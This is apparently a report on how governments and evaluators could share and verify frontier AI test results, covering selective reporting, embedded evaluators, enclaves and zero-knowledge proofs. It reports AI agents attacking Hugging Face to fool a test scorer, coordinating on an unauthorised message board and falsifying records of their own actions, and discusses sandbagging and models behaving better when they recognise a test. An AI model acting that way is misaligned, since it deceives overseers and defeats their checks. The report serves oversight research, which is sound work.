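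The agreement does not cover the decision to approve a medicine. In 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she considered the safety evidence inadequate, although West Germany and Britain already allowed its sale. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and many more American children would have been harmed if the FDA had adopted the European decisions. Even close partners can share inspection work while each makes its own final decision.

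The Common Criteria let countries rely on one another's assessments of security products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer specifies the exact version, its configuration and the security claims. A licensed laboratory tests that version against the claims, a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and about 30 countries accept it. The authorities also assess one another's schemes periodically. When the manufacturer changes the product, it must show that the change is minor or have the product tested again.

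The limits on recognition under the Common Criteria are instructive for AI. In 2014 the members reduced general recognition from the fourth of seven assurance levels to the second. They kept wider recognition for products tested against jointly written requirements, because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. A smaller group of European countries accepted one another's certificates at higher levels, particularly for smart cards. Critics have long complained that manufacturers have products evaluated in narrow configurations that few customers use. The certificate is of little use to a customer who installs the product differently.

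### What AI testing lacks

AI evaluators have not yet agreed on a common test. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols" but gives little guidance on what these are. American agencies also call for evaluation but leave the technical details to industry. This restraint is understandable in a field that changes quickly, but two authorities can't accept each other's results on hacking ability if one tests it with puzzles and the other with a simulated corporate network.

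Even the same test can give different results. El Filali and Bedar report that details such as text spacing can shift a model's score considerably. Factory inspectors don't face an equivalent problem. A model also changes faster than a medicine factory or a smart card. A certificate for one version and configuration might stay accurate for only a few weeks, and a hosted model can change without the customer noticing.

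There is no common pass mark either. Developers define their own danger thresholds, and METR could not see the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. One authority could confirm that another had measured a model correctly and still disagree about whether the result was acceptable.

Confidentiality makes it harder for evaluators to pass on the evidence. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the evaluator's own work counts as OpenAI's confidential information. A European authority might therefore see an American evaluator's conclusion but not the transcripts. The medicines agreement would be much weaker if a drug company could stop inspectors from exchanging reports.

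The authorities also need comparable skills and a way to check each other. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. It relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential work. Still, a country can found an institute much faster than it can build a team that knows how to get the best hacking performance out of a new model. Even if the institute were accredited, others would still need to observe its work, as the FDA did in Europe.

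Unlike medicines, the AI models that matter mostly come from a few companies. Dozens of governments want to know about the same systems, so a good shared test could save an unusual amount of work. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, announced a plan with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to let developers test a model once and share the results with a network of government institutes. Sharing was optional, and Scale mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects. These would be easier to start with than weapons or hacking, because many of the questions have clear answers and the results are less dangerous to share.

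A first agreement on testing for dangerous abilities could be as narrow in scope as the Common Criteria. Two institutes might write one hacking test together, run it on the same model, and compare their scores and transcripts. If they kept getting similar results, they could take turns testing new models, with each result valid only for the version and settings tested. Each government could then decide for itself how to respond to the score.

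## Checking that shared results are true and complete

A regulator or bank that receives an evaluation report usually has only the developer's word for what happened in the test. It can't see from the report alone:

- whether the model the developer tested is the one it released
- whether the score is accurate
- whether the developer left out other runs
- whether the model showed its full ability

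A developer may test a model in April, train it further in May and release it in June under the same name, so the April results may not describe the released model. A score can also be wrong because of a bug in the scoring or because the model cheated on the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

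### How leaving out runs hides a danger

Suppose a model scores above a danger threshold in half of its test runs. If the developer runs the test once and reports the score, that score will be below the threshold 50% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the reported score will be above the threshold only when all five are, which happens about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Readers will therefore see no sign of the danger about 97% of the time, even though the published score is genuine.

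The table shows how much a reader learns from each way of reporting, assuming 10% of models are dangerous in this sense and the rest never exceed the threshold.

| What the developer reports | Chance that a dangerous model looks safe | Chance that a model that looks safe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 50% | 5.3% |
| The lowest of five runs | 97% | 9.7% |
| All five runs | 3% | 0.3% |

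A reader who mistakes the lowest result from five runs for the result of a single run will think the risk has fallen by almost half, when it has barely changed from 10%.

A crash, an outdated prompt or a faulty marker is a good reason to discard a run. But if staff look harder for these faults in alarming runs than in reassuring ones, they will introduce the same bias, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

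Selective reporting can greatly distort the evidence, as it did with antidepressants. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The agency considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because many unfavourable trials were never published and some others were published with a favourable slant. Turner and colleagues could make this comparison only because the agency had a list of the trials, and AI evaluation has no such register.

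### Why silence doesn't give bad results away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a reason to expect companies to disclose bad results voluntarily. Suppose developers' models have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 10, with equally many at each score, and each developer knows its score and can prove it. If customers assume that a silent developer has the average score, 5.5, every developer with a 6 or more gains by disclosing. The silent developers then have scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with a score of 1 stay silent, and customers can infer their score from their silence.

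The argument works only if readers know that the developer has a result. They often don't, because few rules specify which tests a developer must run. Suppose half the developers have never run the test, for reasons unrelated to safety. Unravelling then stops early, and developers with scores from 1 to 4 can stay silent, because a reader's best estimate of a silent developer's score is about 4.6. The economist Ronald Dye described this effect in 1985. Readers' uncertainty about whether a result exists also gives a developer that fears a bad score a reason not to test.

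Disclosure also has to have few drawbacks, and the developer has to be able to prove what it discloses. A developer can withhold a worrying biology result by citing information hazards or trade secrets, sometimes rightly, so readers can't treat its silence as an admission. If it publishes a score, readers can't tell whether it chose the lowest of five scores.

Readers must also agree on which results are good. A high hacking score alarms a regulator but may attract a security company that wants a capable model. Finally, readers must be suspicious when results are withheld. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, the people receiving information were not suspicious enough, and participants with poor results took advantage by withholding them. An experienced regulator would probably notice and question missing results more than a hospital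 manager with an hour to choose a supplier.

Unravelling, the pressure to disclose results because others assume that withheld ones are bad, has some effect when a developer stops publishing a figure it used to publish. Regulators could extend this pressure to other cases by making sure they know which tests a developer has run.

### Logs, samples and repeated runs

The easiest way to check shared results is to log tests in advance. Before a test, the developer would give an outside body the model version, the planned number of runs, the scoring rule and the danger threshold. The recipient could later compare the log with the report and ask about any missing runs. When METR reviewed gpt-oss, a dated log held by an outside body could have confirmed that OpenAI set its undisclosed biology thresholds in advance.

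Medical researchers have long experience with registration. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart and lung trials funded by an American health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and declare the main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

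A developer could still get around a log by running the test informally first and registering only the versions it expects to pass. Computing records might reveal the informal tests. Attestation, a signed technical proof of which software ran on which hardware, could show that the logged model is the one on sale.

Sampling transcripts takes more work, since someone has to read them, but it can reveal a wrong score. The recipient, rather than the developer, should draw the sample, and should do so at random. The five samples that the EU's Code of Practice requires are too few to catch uncommon cheating reliably. For a 95% chance of including at least one instance of cheating, the recipient needs 59 transcripts if the model cheats in 5% of its runs, or 299 if it cheats in 1%. A large sample doesn't help if the developer removed the worst transcripts beforehand.

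Repeating part of a test avoids that problem, because the outside evaluator produces its own runs. If the model exceeds the threshold half the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five new runs will exceed it. An evaluator with little time should repeat the tasks on which a wrong score would change the decision. After release, it can put the same questions to the public version, and a large difference in results would suggest that the developer had tested something other than what it released.

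A short outside test may have a purpose other than checking the developer's results, however. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved. A customer who sees METR's name in the system card should not assume that METR confirmed Anthropic's own scores.

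### Interviewing staff

Employees may know about a rushed test or an abandoned run that isn't in any document. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. An interviewer can ask two people separately how the team chose the published runs. Interviews take senior staff away from their work and depend on their willingness to speak.

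That willingness may have declined at OpenAI after the company dismissed three employees in October 2026. A spokesperson said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whichever account is right, cautious employees may now tell evaluators less. Written permission to answer evaluators' questions would help, provided the company could not punish anyone for what they said.

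### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR combined several of these checks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

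OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, planned remedies or own investigation. It also could not ask how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

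METR initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a set is a poor guide to how common the behaviour was, because it omits agents that did nothing striking. After METR objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied a broader set. METR eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It also spoke to nine researchers.

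METR then tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small pieces, so METR estimated that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity. METR could run this check because it had two records of the same events. A regulator could run a similar check by comparing transcripts with a log of tests or with a developer's computing bills.

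METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, also names an internal model as the main cause. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's work for its own report.

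In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR saw only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators normally treat a transcript as the best evidence of what a model did, but because agents can falsify transcripts, evaluators also need a record that the model cannot alter.

METR's own analysis had a related weakness, because the team could not read so many long transcripts in six days and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled the team. METR also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data.

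OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but it admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. This suggests that readers should put more weight on METR's numbers than on its choice of emphasis.

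### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for months and can look for problems instead of waiting for the company to report them. With enough access, the evaluator could compare a published score with every run the company had recorded. In a small precedent from March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

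On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a business partnership with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

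Agreeing on what outside reviewers could publish was harder than agreeing on their access. In October, NDTV carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has given METR more access than it has given any other evaluator. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

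METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those inspectors, who have legal authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

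A project that Anthropic agreed to before it promised embedded evaluators shows how such rights can work in practice. On November 5, METR published two reports from this project, based on extensive internal data, staff interviews and a private version of the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed.

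Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and at least outline the important evidence it had to leave out.

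Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That information hazard is real, but withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. A second evaluator or the EU's AI Office could read the full text and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

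### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that evaluators can receive source code, training data, test results and model versions saved during training, depending on the task.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims and models only |
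| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people and stay only briefly. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This last objection is the most serious, because evaluators can hardly check this from outside the company. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White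 House accord. They may yet lead to broader access, and OpenAI has already discussed a second, wider study with Transluce for early 2027.

Apollo negotiated some protection against selective reporting. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

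A right to announce a refusal partly restores the conditions for unravelling, because readers then know that OpenAI withheld an answer and can suspect that it was unfavourable. But the right covers only questions within the pilot's scope. Apollo's team will study whether models subvert oversight, so it would have no particular reason to notice if OpenAI had dropped four runs of a biology test.

### Models that underperform in tests

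A developer can report every run accurately and still understate the danger if the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A model may also recognise a test and behave better, for instance by refusing a request it would accept from an ordinary customer. Joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

Repeating the same test helps little here. The 97% chance of catching a danger in five runs holds only if the runs are independent. If the model recognises the test every time, all five runs will be wrong in the same way.

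Evaluators can look in a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test, and OpenAI gave several outside organisations access to GPT-5's chain of thought partly for this reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, which made METR's work much easier. Evaluators can't count on this with future models. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo's pilot will examine whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

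Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or train a copy to do as well as it can on the tested task. If a little training produces a large improvement, the original score was probably too low. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden ability, so evaluators should report which ones they tried.

### Results with and without safeguards

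Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls on developers to report results both with and without them. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could do after defeating the filters or stealing the model, while results with safeguards show what the same attacker could get from the product as sold.

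Researchers tested four models that are now old. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and the other three with fewer than 15%. OpenAI's o1 therefore looked as dangerous as GPT-4o when judged on knowledge alone, and much like Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged on refusals alone, although it would be considerably more useful than Gemini to someone who got past its safeguards.

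Bowen and colleagues had no access to model versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough for the public models to answer. They describe the exercise as a demonstration and their danger thresholds as arbitrary. According to their survey, Anthropic at the time published results only for versions that rarely refused, and Google only for versions with safeguards. Developers now give some outside testers both kinds, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking tests of GPT-5.

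Recipients don't always get results both with and without safeguards. UK AISI's published attack rate for GPT-6 Astra, for example, was measured with the model's hacking filters off. Regulators need both figures from the same model version and the same test, because otherwise they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers tell the public, at a minimum, whether the model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance.

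The figure with safeguards should also come with the number of attempts the testers made. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

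## Technical ways to test a model while both sides keep their secrets

An outside evaluator who wants to repeat a developer's test usually has to send the questions to the developer's own servers, because the developer will not hand over the model. The developer could then train its next model on those questions, by accident or on purpose. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current methods of outside testing handle this conflict poorly and often neglect the evaluator's need to keep its questions secret.

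They define the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual.

An evaluator may want the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because they give a precise score with fewer repeated runs. The owner may refuse because outsiders can use the same numbers to work out parts of the model's design. The evaluator hides its questions and scoring method, but the owner needs to know what the evaluator's code will do with the weights. Some conflicts are easy to settle. A developer that doesn't want to describe its model versions can give each one an arbitrary ID number, which identifies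 the tested version without revealing anything about it.

### Why evaluators withhold their questions

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and they generally got half the questions right. The best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

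Scale has held the questions back so that models can't learn them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

But a held-out test becomes less secret each time somebody uses it. If Scale reached any of the 30 models through an ordinary API, the questions arrived on the developer's servers as readable text. A developer can promise not to log them, but the evaluator can't check, and a backup or debugging tool might keep a copy anyway. Bucknall and colleagues give this risk as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and not the fully held-out one.

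Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to criticise the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post on private benchmarks, warns that the companies that write them often do business with the developers they test, and that a model trained on data from the experts who worked on the benchmark may have an unfair advantage. Scale sells training data, so both concerns apply to it.

### A test inside a secure enclave

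A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluator and a developer can use one to run a test together:

1. The developer supplies a mock version of its model, with the same inputs and outputs but none of the real content. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
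2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed report is the attestation.
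4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
6. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

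A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it identifies. The software's publisher should therefore release source code that always builds into exactly the same program. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints, and a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution.

The code can contain secrets too. A developer's program for running its model may reveal how the company built the model, but the evaluator can't safely approve code it can't read, because that code might copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would allow basic arithmetic but nothing that can send data over a network.

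Signed results could also help customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing them in a public registry. A bank could then check that the model answering its requests is the one that passed the test, as long as the developer also serves the model from an enclave.

### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who obtains its keys can sign false attestations. Some of the chip's software is also closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one evaluator.

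They also argue that a cloud provider could break the protection only by colluding with the manufacturer, which looks too optimistic. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has.

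Ordinary software mistakes are probably a more common danger. Meta uses enclaves with AMD and Nvidia chips to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system, it found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees (Trail of Bits, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta had these problems despite having one of the world's largest engineering staffs and a strong reason to avoid them, so a small evaluator that rents an enclave for a week will probably need outside help.

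### The trials so far

| Trial | Model | Test | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, a public model from 2019 | Five rows of a biology dataset | An Nvidia H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Reading the model's internal activity | Eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| Google with AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unused prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark | One H100 on Google's cloud |
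| Google with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts about content harmful in Singapore | Google's cloud |

The first trial involved no real secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the privacy software PySyft, wanted to see whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) concludes that the slow part is getting people to agree. Participants also found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

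Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a more ambitious test in which its evaluators looked at the model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, which may show things that its answers do not. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they have an interest in the result, but they also explain the delay. Encryption slows the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics chips, and the inspection tool greatly increases that traffic. Ordinary use of a model in an enclave is only about 5% to 7% slower.

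Inspection adds more time than encryption. In one set of timings, a job took 0.45 seconds in normal use, 1.57 seconds with the inspection tool and 2.17 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. The trial shows that an enclave can handle a very large model, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it doesn't show that a developer would trust an enclave with a secret one.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google had taken that step. The evaluators were Singapore's institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. They could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the benchmark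 organisation MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the pilot. Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the software that runs Gemini, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not read or check against the agreed list. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

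Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. AVERI's prompts were well protected against leaking into training data by accident, but much less so against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them. A competing cloud company could host the next trial, but Google would then have to trust a rival's data centre with its model weights.

The model was also more than a year old and small enough to fit on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and people who watch the timing of messages between those chips might learn about the model's design. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next. Their technical report does not give Gemini's scores or the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

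### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer can keep its model on its own machines and still prove that a score came from that model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
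2. The evaluator sends the questions and the rule for marking the answers.
3. The developer runs the model and writes the whole calculation as equations that link the weights, the questions, the answers and the score.
4. It produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy every equation.
5. The evaluator checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the test again.

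Many of these systems turn the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the evaluator picks a point at random from *p* possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. For a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, this limit is about 3 in 10³³. The evaluator can therefore check a huge calculation at a few random points, while further cryptography hides the weights.

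This method removes the need to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider, but it protects only the developer's secrets. The developer sees the evaluator's questions because it has to run the model on them. When Tobin South and colleagues proposed such proofs for test scores in 2024, they assumed that the questions were public. An evaluator can keep its questions secret until the developer has published the commitment, so that the developer can't train the tested model on them. But the developer can still train its next model on them, so the evaluator has to write a new test.

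### What proofs cost

The main objection to zero-knowledge proofs used to be the amount of computation they need, which some widely repeated estimates overstate. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a system called zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The estimate treats zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds as the time for one token. But *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer system, puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. At that rate, 803 seconds is enough for about 2,000 tokens, so the whole answer would take about 13 minutes.

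Newer systems are much faster. Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it runs on a better graphics chip. It does not yet hide the weights, so a developer could not use it for a secret model. FlashProve, another 2026 system, hides them and needs 0.56 picoseconds on a larger model, counting only the parameters active for each token.

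The table shows how much the figures vary with the method and the hardware. The first row comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used an ordinary processor. The third comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for the related but different task of proving how a developer trained a model.

| System | Largest model measured | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
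| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds for about 2,000 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

The developer also has to compute the commitment, though only once per model. In the zkLLMPoT measurements, this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. If the time kept growing at that rate, computing the commitment for a model the size of GLM-5.1 would take more than a day.

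*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds to produce but only 2.36 seconds to check, and was smaller than a typical photograph. The paper also offers a much faster method, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. But each of these proofs has to include some of the model's weights, which a developer wants to keep secret.

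A short test is feasible at these rates. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers all 600 DualChem questions, with each question and its answer totaling 500 tokens, for 300,000 tokens overall. The proof would take about 4.7 hours on one H100 chip at FlashProve's rate, compared with 10.5 days at zkLLM's. But these systems have been timed on short pieces of text, and a full safety test of a commercial frontier model would be much larger than any of the measurements above.

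### Secrets in the output

An enclave protects what is inside it, but the evaluator still has to receive results from it. An evaluator who receives only an average score learns little, and the developer's secrets stay safe. Transcripts and activations would show the evaluator much more about the model's behaviour, but the evaluator could also use them to reconstruct part of the model.

Limits on output size help protect a model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model fill about 1.5 terabytes, so a 10-megabyte report could carry at most about one part in 150,000 of them. But such limits do little to protect secrets that fit in one line, such as the number of layers in a model or a clever trick in its code. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators selected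 signals from inside the model, with a controlled exit for anything they take away.

The evaluator, too, has trouble keeping its prompts secret from the developer. A developer that received the model's answers could often guess the prompts, since an answer about making a particular compound reveals what the evaluator asked. In its pilot, Google received neither the prompts nor the answers, which protected the prompts but also meant that it could not learn from the test which requests had got past Gemini's safeguards. An evaluator who finds a dangerous failure this way has to choose between keeping the prompt secret for future tests and giving it to the developer, who needs it to fix the failure.

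### Experts and agents

Enclaves suit tests that both sides can agree on in advance. An expert attacker, however, chooses each question after reading the last answer. Both sides could approve a program that lets the expert chat freely with the model, but any new tool or method of examining the model's internals would need another round of approval. If every round took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 trial, ten changes would take more than half a working day.

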